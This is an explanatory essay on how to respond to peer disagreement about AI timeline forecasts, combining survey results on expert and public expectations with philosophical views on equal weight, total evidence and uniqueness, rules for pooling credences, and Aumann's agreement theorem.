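# Peer disagreement about AI forecasts: when to move toward the people around you and when not to

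## The question, the parties and how far apart they are now

Peer disagreement is a problem in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. It arises when someone who has thought a question through learns that another person, apparently just as well placed to answer it, disagrees. Philosophers differ on how far each should then move toward the other's view. Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are a hard practical case. Informed people put the arrival of very powerful AI anywhere from 2027 to the second half of the century, nobody can look up the answer yet, and many forecasters spend most of their time with people who share their expectations.

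The problem is hardest for people whose expectations differ from those of nearly everyone they know. Suppose Ana gives a 60% chance that by the end of 2031 there will be transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Her friends give it about 5%. Ben gives it 15%, and his colleagues, who move in AI circles, give it about 75%. If both adopted the view of the people around them, Ana would move to near 5% and Ben to near 75%, so they would still disagree, with their positions reversed. They can't both be right to do this, at least if the two groups are equally good judges of the matter.

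Ana's 60% is a credence, a degree of belief given as a probability between 0 and 1. It is one point on her timeline, which is her whole probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches the stated threshold. A gap in percentage points can understate how far apart two people's credences are, especially when one is close to 0 or 1, so it helps to convert them to log odds. The log odds of a credence p are the natural logarithm of p/(1-p), and on this scale independent pieces of evidence add up. For Ana, 0.6/0.4 is 1.5, and the logarithm of 1.5 is about 0.41. Her friends' 5% is about -2.94, so they are 3.35 apart. To move to Ana's credence, a friend would need evidence about 28 times as probable if transformative AI arrives by 2031 as if it does not. Ben's gap with his colleagues is wider in percentage points (60 against 55), but to move down to his credence they would need evidence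 only 17 times as probable if the event they are forecasting does not happen as if it does.

One person can also hold two different beliefs about the same question. Ana's independent impression is what she would believe from the evidence and arguments alone, leaving out what others believe. Her all-things-considered belief also takes their opinions into account. The 60% and the 15% are independent impressions, and what Ana and Ben should believe all things considered is still open.

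People rarely say in conversation which of the two they are reporting, but some forecasters do. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had to estimate how quickly AI's speed-up of programming is growing. Surveys of staff at the AI company Anthropic suggested that it doubles about every three and a half months. Kokotajlo used five months, partly in deference to two other researchers who thought the growth was slower.

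### Who expects what

The broadest survey of current opinion is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025 and plans to run monthly for three years. According to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the panel started with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, generalists with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-term geopolitical questions. About 1,400 members of the public also answer, and the institute weights their answers to match the US population.

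In the eighth wave of its survey, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039 and a three-in-four chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

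The institute has also tracked how opinion has moved since the summer of 2025, using a scale of social impact instead of AGI dates. The Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised, ranks technologies by how much they change society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity is at level 8, and level 10 is for changes as large as the rise of humans. Panelists forecast the level AI will have reached by 2040. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. Most individuals (74%) stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, while 15% went up by more than a point and 11% went down by more than a point.

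Level 9 is a fair stand-in for transformative AI because the institute's examples of it include the Industrial Revolution. In spring 2026 the average expert gave 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Together, these give a 35% chance of something at least as large as the Industrial Revolution by 2040, nine years after the date Ana and Ben have in mind. Superforecasters put that chance at 31.5%.

The large differences in LEAP's forecasts are between individuals within each group, and the results give little support to the common picture of economists as sceptics, company people as enthusiasts and superforecasters as the cautious ones in between. In the first three waves, the institute made 408 pairwise comparisons among computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and found a statistically significant difference in 32, not many more than chance would produce. Superforecasters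 did lean toward less progress than experts in 2025, but by spring 2026 they expected AGI slightly sooner. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute roughly half of the total variation in expert forecasts to disagreement between people, and the other half to each person's own uncertainty. For example, the most optimistic quarter of experts expected drugs discovered by AI to account for at least 50% of sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter expected 10% or less.

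The picture is different inside a frontier AI company, and LEAP could easily miss this because only 20 of its 76 industry panelists worked at one of five leading firms when the panel began. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked the American public and Anthropic's staff mostly the same questions. 39% of US adults and 91% of staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

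Park (2026), *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a detailed Korean account of the study, describes the method. In August 2026 the polling company Morning Consult questioned 10,980 adults from an online panel that people join voluntarily, and Anthropic polled 1,334 of its own employees. The question listed eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, and asked when AI could do each as well as a skilled expert, whether or not anyone would use it that way. Half of the adults answered about 2027 and half about 2030. The adults could answer "don't know", and the researchers excluded those answers, which made up between 12% and 21% depending on the question. Staff had no "don't know" option but could skip a question. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September with 7,613 adults, the 39% had risen to 44%. None of these details comes close to explaining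 a gap of about fifty points.

American workers and Anthropic's staff mostly agree about what AI can do today. In both groups, people who expect AI to take over more of their own work also expect higher unemployment. But the groups disagree about how fast AI will progress from here. American workers expect, on average, that by 2030 AI will be able to do tasks that take up 28% of their working time, while Anthropic's staff expect 75%.

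Company leaders have made even bolder forecasts in public. The institute's launch post for LEAP collects some of their 2025 statements. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected systems broadly better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would probably arrive during the presidential term ending in January 2029. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said it was five to ten years away, possibly closer to five. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of LEAP forecasts fall far short of what such leaders have warned of.

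The earliest dates in any detailed forecast now come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group that publishes its models and revises its dates every few months. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027, so each author's median falls in that year. They define such a researcher roughly as AI so capable that an AI company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

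Their main reason was a report by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as it has historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself accounts for most of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had until then put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%.

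Some readers of the same METR report don't go that far. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting.

### Disagreements that are only apparent

How well each of these groups has predicted AI so far is a separate issue. Many of the figures above are answers to different questions, so it is worth checking which gaps are real before taking sides.

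The 39% and the 91% are shares of people, not credences. Someone who thinks a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 is 45% likely would presumably name a later date, and so would someone who thinks it is 2% likely. A group could be almost unanimous even if every member were only slightly more confident than not. The staff survey shows that Anthropic's employees are mostly on the same side of 50%, but not how far from it they are.

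Conditions cause similar trouble. LEAP's median of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, so it doesn't mean that experts expect AGI by 2050. If the median expert gives an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100, the unconditional probability of AGI is about 20% by 2039 and 40% (0.8 times 0.5) by 2050, and the unconditional median falls in the late 2050s. These figures are rough because medians of separate answers don't multiply exactly. The AI Futures Project uses a different condition, that nobody slows development down. Someone who gives an event 70% under that condition, and sees a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, should give it 49% overall. They therefore agree with a friend who gives it 49% without any condition.

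People also confuse the most likely year with the median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, and many readers took that as the date the forecasters expected. In November 2025 the forecasters added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The median is usually later because AI cannot arrive earlier than now but can arrive very late, which gives the forecast a long tail.

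Forecasters also use different thresholds. Mowshowitz lists six meanings of "timelines", including the time until a system with particular abilities exists, the time until it has some effect in the physical world, and the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. These could be years apart. One of Ana's friends might be among the 39% who expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and still give only 5% to an industrial revolution by 2031, since a discovery in a laboratory need not change how most people live. Even the same forecasters have switched thresholds within a year. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid 2028 for an AI that could replace a company's programmers. The November forecast was about researchers, so it and the new date don't form one series.

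The wording of a question can move the answer by decades, even when the threshold is logically the same. In the best-known case, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. It asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. A sceptic and an enthusiast could therefore cite the same survey for dates 69 years apart.

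People's estimates also depend on the format in which they answer. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute reported a median estimate of 5% for human extinction by 2100 when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. Answer format has a milder effect in surveys of attitudes. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of what Americans think of AI and found that many people choose a middle answer when they can (37% did in one by the Pew Research Center), which leaves fewer who report a positive view. But the overall balance of opinion was the same in all five.

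LEAP itself had to correct a mistake of this kind. In 2025 the institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer. Even in the slow one, AI handles about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and a panelist who expected less had no lower option. The institute asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, and in November 2025 the institute published this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

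A predicted share of votes, however, is not a probability. Suppose one panelist thinks it is a coin toss whether progress will be so fast that everyone picks "rapid" or so slow that nobody does, while another is certain that the panel will split evenly. Both could answer 50%, but the first gives an even chance to unmistakably rapid progress and the second gives it almost none. Readers raised the problem, and the pseudonymous blogger titotal explained it in detail. By 2 December the institute had changed its report. It also corrected the launch post, according to a comment there. The corrected post now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the rapid scenario fits best. The AGI question in the eighth wave also depends on what panelists will say later, but it asks for the probability that a majority will agree, so its 80% is a credence.

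Some gaps do not shrink under this sort of checking. Besides the superhuman researcher, the AI Futures Project forecasts an AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, a higher bar than LEAP's 90th-percentile professional. Its forecasters put the probability of such an AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. The median LEAP expert gives about a 20% chance that AI will meet the lower bar by 2039. Some of the difference may come from LEAP's requirement that the system be on sale at a limited price, from the assumption of no slowdown, and from the panel having answered months before METR's report, but it is hard to see how these could explain a gap of more than a decade.

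So Ana and Ben each disagree with the people they know, but not with everyone. Ben's 15% by 2031 looks ordinary, perhaps even a little high, compared with the LEAP panel's forecasts, and his colleagues' forecasts stand out. Ana's 60% is far above the panel's forecasts, but the AI Futures Project would probably consider it cautious.

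## Two people with the same evidence who disagree

Philosophers usually study peer disagreement in cases much simpler than Ana's or Ben's. In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, Christensen (2007) imagines that you and four friends finish dinner, agree on a 20% tip and split the cost evenly. Everyone can see the total. You do the sum in your head and become highly confident that each person owes $43. One of your friends does the same and becomes just as confident that it's $45. The two of you have done this many times and usually agree, and when you haven't, each of you has been right about equally often. Neither of you is especially tired or has drunk more wine than the other, and neither felt more or less sure than usual.

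Christensen thinks you should become less confident of $43 and give the two figures roughly equal credence. Even philosophers who reject his general view usually accept this advice. They disagree about why it is right, and the reason determines whether the same advice holds for a question like Ana's.

Suppose instead that your friend says $450, which is more than the whole bill. You hardly need to change your answer, even though your friend's record is as good as before. A theory of disagreement has to explain the difference between the two cases without letting people dismiss every answer they dislike.

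### The argument for equal weight

According to the equal weight view, a peer's opinion should count as much as your own. The argument for it starts with the definition of a peer. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) counts a friend as your epistemic peer on a question if, before working out the answer, you would think the two of you equally likely to be wrong if you disagreed. Other philosophers often reserve the term for people who have the same evidence and are equally intelligent, careful and unbiased. Elga's definition depends only on expected accuracy, so a friend could match you in all those respects and still not be your peer on AI, if you had good reason to expect worse forecasts from them. In the restaurant case, you can use the record of past bills to tell who is a peer, but this is much harder to do in most real disputes.

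The argument also needs a rule about which reasons you may use against the other person. In a later paper, *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen calls this rule Independence: when you assess how much someone's opinion on a question is worth, you shouldn't rely on the reasoning behind your own opinion on it. Without such a rule, you could argue that the share is $43 and your friend got $45, so your friend must have made a mistake. You could dismiss any number of people this way, including 17 expert mental calculators at the table who all got $45. Dismissing them would be plainly irrational even if $43 later turned out to be correct.

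Two people with equally good records did the same calculation, and at least one of them made a mistake. Once you set your own sum aside, you have no reason to think the mistake was your friend's rather than yours. Christensen argues for meeting halfway with an example of two doctors. You give diagnosis A 65% and diagnosis B 35%, and your colleague gives the reverse. If your colleague were even slightly more reliable than you, you should treat the patient for B, which means moving more than halfway. It would therefore be strange if you should move much less than halfway when the two of you are equally reliable.

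In another argument, Elga imagines you and a friend judging a long series of close horse races by eye without learning the results. Whenever you disagree, you are 70% confident that you saw correctly. After a hundred disagreements, you would expect to have been right about 70 times and would be almost certain that you were the better judge, even though you had learned only that the two of you often disagree. Elga considers this absurd. It is just as absurd if you really are the better judge, because comparing verdicts could not have shown you that.

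In Elga's full version of the view, you should be as confident that you are right as you would have been, before thinking the question through, that you would be right if a disagreement arose in these circumstances. If you already believed that your friend would be the mistaken one in 80% of disagreements in very hot weather, then when you disagree during a heatwave, you should be 80% confident that your friend is mistaken. So the view also covers people you consider better or worse judges than yourself, and it doesn't always require moving halfway toward the other person's answer.

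Elga thinks this also explains why you can dismiss your friend's answer of $450. One circumstance of the disagreement is that the figure strikes you as insane, and before dinner you would have expected to be right in a disagreement like that. Christensen's explanation is that you have compared $450 with the total, which is more reliable than mental arithmetic, and your friend evidently hasn't. Bogardus (2009) finds both explanations inadequate and offers another, based on the difference between knowing something from reports and knowing it by direct acquaintance.

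Elga's explanation implies that if you and a friend find each other's forecasts equally absurd, and each of you has been right equally often in past disagreements of this sort, you should give the two forecasts equal weight. Ana may think her friends' 5% is absurdly low, but if they think her 60% is absurdly high, her reaction gives her little reason to dismiss their forecast unless she has grounds for trusting her own sense of absurdity more than theirs.

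### Does the original evidence still count?

Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, argues that anyone who follows the equal weight view discards the evidence. Suppose two people study the same material, which supports a credence of 0.2 in some hypothesis. One reads it correctly and arrives at 0.2, while the other badly overestimates it and arrives at 0.8. If they split the difference, both end up at 0.5, and they would have done so whatever the material supported. The problem is worse when both are wrong. If the evidence supports 0.3 and they start at 0.7 and 0.9, they will settle on 0.8, which seems to make a high credence reasonable only because they averaged two overestimates.

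Kelly's alternative is the total evidence view. What you should believe depends on both the original evidence and the evidence that other people's opinions provide, and there is no general formula for weighing the two. A mathematician who has found a valid proof should still lose some confidence in it if colleagues all independently judge it unsound. But a colleague's belief is evidence because it tends to go along with the truth, as the colour of litmus paper does, and Kelly sees no reason why it should cancel all the other evidence. The person who correctly arrived at 0.2 should therefore end up somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5. In the $450 case, what you know about the total outweighs your friend's opinion.

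Christensen replies that responding properly to a friend's opinion, which is only one piece of evidence, doesn't make your belief rational all things considered. He adds that the pair who settle on 0.8 have responded correctly to each other's opinions but are still at fault for misreading the original evidence.

The other reply is that your own opinion can't be evidence for you in the way it is for a bystander. Christensen imagines taking part in a drug trial, with a 50% chance of having swallowed a pill that impairs people's algebra without their noticing. He has to take that chance into account when he works on an algebra problem, but a bystander working on the same problem doesn't. Similarly, suppose a bystander reads the evidence as supporting 0.2, then meets one peer at 0.2 and another at 0.8. The bystander can weigh the first peer's agreement against the second's disagreement. The first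 peer has only the disagreement to weigh, because nobody can use their own conclusion to check itself.

Kelly is probably right that the quality of your original reasoning affects how well supported your final belief is. But the total evidence view is hard to use as advice, because people should move less under it if they have read the evidence correctly, and both sides believe they have. Ana would stay near 60% and her friends near 5%. Kelly's objection is more useful as a warning against comparing only the final numbers. If two people started from the same material and ended up at 0.2 and 0.8, at least one of them has probably misread it, and they could learn much more from rereading it than from splitting the difference. The choice between the two views also matters less as the number of peers grows. Kelly accepts that enough independent opinions will outweigh the original evidence, although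 real opinions are seldom that independent.

### What you know about yourself

Some philosophers deny that you should give a peer's opinion the same weight as your own. Richard Foley argued that a stranger's opinion ordinarily deserves some trust, but not when it conflicts with yours, because the conflict makes the stranger unreliable from your point of view. David Enoch objected that you can't treat yourself as just one more measuring instrument. You have to judge from your own perspective, and if you believe that each person's share of the bill is $43, you have some reason to think that a friend who gets $45 has made a mistake.

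Christensen answers this kind of objection, as Foley and Kelly put it, with an example about two watches. Yours reads 4:10, and your friend's, which is the same make and age, reads 4:20. The disagreement is equally good evidence that your friend's watch is fast and that yours is slow, regardless of which one you are wearing. Because a person isn't a watch, Christensen adds a version from the first-person perspective. Two weather forecasters with equally good records are about to study the same data. One of them asks who would be more likely to have made a mistake if their forecasts came out at 55% and 45%. Before they start, the answer is that both are equally likely to be wrong. The forecaster also knows in advance that their own reasoning will seem convincing to them whatever happens, so finding it convincing later gives them no reason to change the answer.

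Jennifer Lackey has described cases in which facts about yourself do seem to matter, and Christensen discusses an example based on hers and others' in a later paper. This time you work out the bill on paper, check it, repeat it on a calculator and get $43 every time. Your friend seems to have been just as careful and says $45. Most people would barely move toward the friend's answer, and Lackey concluded that Christensen should give up Independence.

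Christensen thinks the case is compatible with it. You know that you were paying attention and aren't joking, but you can't be quite as sure of either about your friend. How much this matters depends on how common ordinary mistakes are. Suppose each of you makes an ordinary mistake in one mental sum out of 100, and there is also a one-in-1,000 chance that your friend is joking or confused in a way you can rule out for yourself. If your answers differ, the chance that your friend is wrong is about 52%. If careful checking cuts ordinary mistakes to one in 100,000, that chance rises to about 99%. You could have worked this out before seeing the bill, so you aren't using your answer to discredit your friend's.

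Ordinary errors of judgement are common in long-range forecasting, unlike in sums checked on a calculator, so a person who knows they are sincere and sober has almost no extra reason to trust their own timeline over a peer's. If Ana has spent months on the question and her friends have not, that might matter more, but it is a reason to doubt that they are her peers.

### Questions that come in clusters

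Critics often complain that the equal weight view would leave people with no convictions. Thoughtful people disagree about nearly every interesting question, so anyone who followed the view would apparently have to suspend judgement about politics, ethics and most of philosophy. Christensen accepts much of this, and holds that people should be less confident than they usually are where conditions for finding the truth are poor, as they are in philosophy.

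Elga tries to avoid the conclusion with the example of Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about abortion. They have also discussed whether people have souls, what rights are and how doctors should treat terminally ill infants, and Ann thinks Beth got most of these wrong. So even when Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she doesn't expect Beth to be right about it, which means Beth isn't her peer on the question.

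Ann could instead set aside her views on the whole cluster of questions. But according to Elga, she would then be setting aside so much of her outlook that there would be no fact about how reliable she thinks Beth is, so the equal weight view would not determine how much weight to give Beth's opinion.

Under this defence, people end up deferring mostly to those who already agree with them. If Ana may discount her friends' views because she thinks they are wrong about related questions, they may discount hers for the same reason, and both sides will become harder to correct. Elga admits this tendency but points out that even like-minded people rarely agree on everything. When two people who share most of their outlook disagree, each still has to give the other's view significant weight.

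Disagreements about the dates in AI forecasts seem closer to this milder sort than to Ann and Beth's. Even Anthropic's staff and American workers mostly agree about what AI can do today. They therefore share a fair amount of common ground for judging how reliable the other side is, so Ana can't easily use Elga's way out.

### Can both people be reasonable?

The uniqueness thesis holds that a given body of evidence supports exactly one credence in a given claim. If the thesis is true, then when two people have the same evidence and different credences, at least one of them has made a mistake. Richard Feldman has defended the thesis, and Roger White has argued for it at length. Permissivists deny it because they think two people can respond faultlessly to the same evidence and still differ.

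Kelly believes that the equal weight view depends on uniqueness. Suppose you give a hypothesis 0.7, a friend gives it slightly less, and each of you has always thought the other's credence reasonable. It's hard to see why meeting should oblige either of you to change your credence. Uniqueness would rule this case out, but it is a very strong claim. It implies that only one set of priors, the credences a person has before the evidence comes in, is fully rational. Hardly any Bayesians, who model belief with probabilities, accept that.

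Christensen tests permissivism on the two doctors, you and your colleague. Diagnosis A is simpler, B fits the data slightly better, and the two of you weigh these merits differently. The treatment for A is extremely painful. If you admit that the evidence supports your colleague's 35% for A just as well as your 65%, you will struggle to justify the treatment by pointing out that 65% is your own estimate.

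Even if a range of credences is reasonable, a wide enough gap between two people's credences suggests that at least one of them is outside that range. Christensen once thought that uniqueness and the case for moving toward a peer's view were closely connected, but he described them as largely separate issues in an interview with the website 3:16.

AI forecasting surely leaves some room for reasonable differences. One person puts more weight on the recent pace of AI progress, another on how slowly earlier technologies changed the economy, and there is no exact formula for weighing the two. But Ana's odds and her friends' differ by a factor of 28. To justify that whole gap, a permissivist would have to think the same evidence allows an extraordinarily wide range of odds.

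### When the disagreement is about disagreement

Weatherson points out that the equal weight view is itself a philosophical position that capable philosophers reject. Suppose you are 90% confident in the view and meet a peer who is 90% confident that it is false. If you split the difference, you fall to 50% and no longer have a firm basis for splitting the difference about anything. So anyone who follows the view among well-informed opponents may have to abandon it.

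In *How to disagree about how to disagree*, Elga (2010) accepts that this refutes any policy of giving ground on every question, since such a policy can give incoherent advice. Elga proposes giving ground on many questions but not on how to respond to disagreement. This exception is less arbitrary than it looks, because nobody can coherently follow a rule that requires them to reject it, so a workable rule for forming beliefs must be partly exempt from itself. The exception doesn't help Ana, because she and her friends are arguing about AI, not epistemology.

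### What equal weight means in numbers

Suppose two peers assign an event probabilities of 70% and 10%. According to Weber, the standard interpretation of the equal weight view is that both should adopt the arithmetic mean, 40%. Neither Elga nor Christensen thinks equal weight always means taking the arithmetic mean.

In principle, you should treat your friend's 10% as evidence like any other and ask how much more likely your friend would be to say 10% if the event were not going to happen than if it were. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (*Updating on the Credences of Others*, 2016) agree that this is the correct method for anyone who can carry it out. But you would need an opinion in advance about everything each peer might report, so people need shortcuts, and different shortcuts suit different situations.

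The plain average is right if you think one of you has read the evidence perfectly, the other has made a mistake, and you can't tell which. If your credences are 70% and 10%, each is equally likely to be the correct one, so the average is 40%. The restaurant bill is close to this case because a sum is either right or wrong.

Forecasters are more likely to be somewhat wrong, some too high and some too low. If two of them have studied the same evidence and each has misjudged its strength a little, it makes more sense to average their log odds, because evidence adds up on that scale. The log odds of 70% and 10% are about 0.85 and -2.20, and their mean is about -0.67, which converts back to about 34%. This is lower than 40%, the average of the two probabilities, because 10% is further from even odds than 70% is and so reflects a stronger judgement about the evidence.

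The two averages also behave differently when new evidence arrives. Suppose both people learn something that is four times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. If they take the plain average first and then update, they go from 40% to about 73%. If each updates first, they reach about 90% and 31%, which average to 61%. The order shouldn't matter, but with the plain average it does. *Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity* (Wilson, 2010) raises a problem of this kind for Elga's framework. With the average in log odds, both orders give 67%.

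Neither average is right if the two people have separate evidence. Suppose they both started at 50%, and each then saw something the other didn't. The person now at 70% has odds of 7 to 3, so their evidence was 7/3 times as likely if the event is going to happen as if it isn't. The person at 10% saw evidence nine times as likely if it isn't. Combining their evidence means multiplying the odds, 7/3 by 1/9, which gives 7/27, or a probability of about 21%. Easwaran and colleagues call this rule Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others". For credences p and q, it gives pq / (pq + (1-p)(1-q)). According to *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024), the rule is appealing because, for opinions about objective chances, it in effect adds the other person's evidence to yours, even if you never hear what it was. Dietrich and List, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2014), likewise choose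 between averaging in log odds and multiplying based on whether people's information is shared or private.

Multiplying can also produce a credence more extreme than either person's. Credences of 97% and 96% combine to about 99.9%, whereas any average lies between them. Easwaran and colleagues call this synergy and argue that it is often what a sensible person would want. If two people have separate grounds for being nearly sure of something, together they have better grounds than either has alone.

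Christensen describes a similar case in which both people have the same evidence. You would be more than 92% confident of something, but you scale back to 92% because you know you make mistakes. A peer who has thought about it in much the same way then reports 91%. You should raise your confidence above 92% rather than lower it to the average, because the peer's answer makes it less likely that you made a mistake.

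But multiplying your odds by your friend's would overshoot here. Suppose the evidence, read correctly, supports 98%, and you allow a one-in-eight chance that you misread it so badly that your answer is no better than a coin toss. That gives 92%. If your friend reaches 91% from the same evidence, the agreement should move you toward 98% but never past it, whereas multiplying the odds gives over 99%.

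The 21% also depends on both people having started at 50%. If they shared a different starting point, multiplying their odds counts it twice, so they need to divide the product by the starting odds. If both started at 10%, the person still at 10% has learned nothing on balance, the person at 70% has seen evidence 21 times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't, and the combined answer is 70%. The same two credences can justify 21% or 70%, depending on where the two people began. For a question like whether transformative AI will arrive by the end of 2031, there is no agreed starting point, and 50% isn't a natural one. Robert Aumann's theorem that ideal reasoners can't knowingly go on disagreeing also depends on a common prior.

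Averaging with people one at a time also makes your final opinion depend on the order in which you meet them. Suppose you start at 70%, meet someone at 10% and split the difference, then do the same with someone at 20%. You end up at 30%. If you had met them in the opposite order, you would end up at 27.5%. The last person you talk to counts for half of your final opinion, even though peers should count equally. You can fix this by remembering everyone's original credence and averaging all three at once, which gives 33%.

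The fix doesn't help if each change of mind has already affected your other beliefs. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, consider someone who revises an opinion after reading a newspaper columnist and then adjusts related opinions to match, using the usual method for uncertain evidence. They prove that Upco, the multiplying rule, is the only standard rule for which the order of consulting people never matters. That is a good reason to prefer multiplying when people have separate evidence, but not when they have read the same reports.

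### From the restaurant bill to a long-range forecast

Disagreements about AI forecasts are almost as symmetrical as the bill case. Ana finds her arguments convincing, and her friends find theirs convincing too. Peter van Inwagen, writing about political opponents who seemed as well informed and able as he was, was inclined to think that he must have some insight that they lacked and he couldn't communicate. Christensen replies that you would need a reason to believe this that doesn't come from the disagreement itself. The reply applies equally to an engineer's feel for where AI is heading and to a sceptic's sense of having seen this sort of excitement before.

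People who disagree about AI forecasts mostly don't have the same evidence. Ana may have spent weeks working with the newest AI systems, while a friend who runs a hospital department knows how long it takes to change anything there. Christensen notes that separate evidence can be just as good as shared evidence. If two people poll similar groups and get conflicting results, each should give the other's poll as much weight as their own, and a slightly smaller poll still deserves a good deal of weight. So Ana can't ignore her friends just because their evidence is different from hers. But their disagreement may shrink once they tell each other what they know. Until they do, neither average is likely to be the right way to combine their credences.

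The diners also know how often each of them makes mistakes, because they have settled dozens of earlier disagreements. No two friends have a comparable record on transformative AI, so the claim that they are peers rests on indirect evidence and is uncertain. Elga's version of the view still applies, because it works for any probability that the other person is right, but the friends have to estimate that probability.

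In the restaurant, a calculator will settle the matter within a minute, so holding a compromise view until then does almost no harm. Ana and her friends may have to base five years of decisions on their compromise. Even the outcome at the end of 2031 won't fully settle who judged better. If transformative AI has arrived by then, the outcome will favour Ana's 60% over her friends' 5% by a factor of 12. If it hasn't, the outcome will favour their forecast over hers by a factor of only about 2.4.

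## Whether honest discussion should bring the sides together, and whether it does

Ana and her friends can keep talking after they share their credences, and how each side reacts to the other's number is new information. The rules for combining credences leave this out because they treat a disagreement as a single exchange of numbers. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that, under certain conditions, two people who know each other's credences must have the same ones.

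The theorem makes three assumptions about two people. They have a common prior, meaning that they would have given every possibility the same probability before either had any evidence. Each revises that prior by Bayesian updating, the method that probability theory prescribes for taking in evidence. Their resulting credences, called posteriors, are common knowledge, which means that each knows the other's credence, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. If all three assumptions hold, the two credences must be equal, even if the people have different evidence and don't tell each other what it is.

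The proof is short. If the credences are common knowledge, both people openly know that the truth lies within some set of possibilities, and within that set the first person would have the same credence, a, whatever they had privately observed. The probability of the event given the whole set is an average of the credences the first person might have had, all of which are a, so it is also a. By the same reasoning, it equals the second person's credence, b. Because the two people share a prior, this probability is the same for both, so a equals b.

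### How two people can agree without giving reasons

Common knowledge is a stronger condition than it sounds, but in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982), John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed that people with a common prior can reach it by taking turns stating their credences.

For example, suppose there are four equally likely states of the world, numbered 1 to 4, and an event E happens in states 1 and 4. One person, A, can tell only whether the state is in {1,2} or in {3,4}. The other, B, can tell only whether it is in {1,2,3} or is state 4. Each knows which states the other can tell apart. The true state is 1.

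A knows that the state is 1 or 2, and E happens in one of these, so A says 1/2. B knows that it is 1, 2 or 3, and E happens in only one of these, so B says 1/3. B learns nothing from A's statement, because A would have said 1/2 in any state. B's statement rules out state 4, where B would have been certain of E, but A already knew the state wasn't 4 and so repeats 1/2.

This time B does learn something. If the state had been 3, A would have started with 3 and 4 as possibilities, ruled out 4 after hearing B, and dropped to 0. A didn't drop, so the state isn't 3. B is left with 1 and 2, and moves to 1/2.

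Before they spoke, A could already work out that B would say 1/3, and B could work out that A would say 1/2, yet they still disagreed. These credences weren't common knowledge, because B didn't know that A knew what B would say. In state 3, A couldn't have told whether B would say 1/3 or 1. After they stated their credences aloud, A stayed at 1/2, and only because of this did B move to 1/2 as well.

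Agreement of this kind doesn't guarantee a good answer. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, A sees one and B sees the other, and they want to know whether the coins match. Both put the probability at 1/2, and repeating their estimates teaches them nothing. If they told each other what they had seen, they would know the answer.

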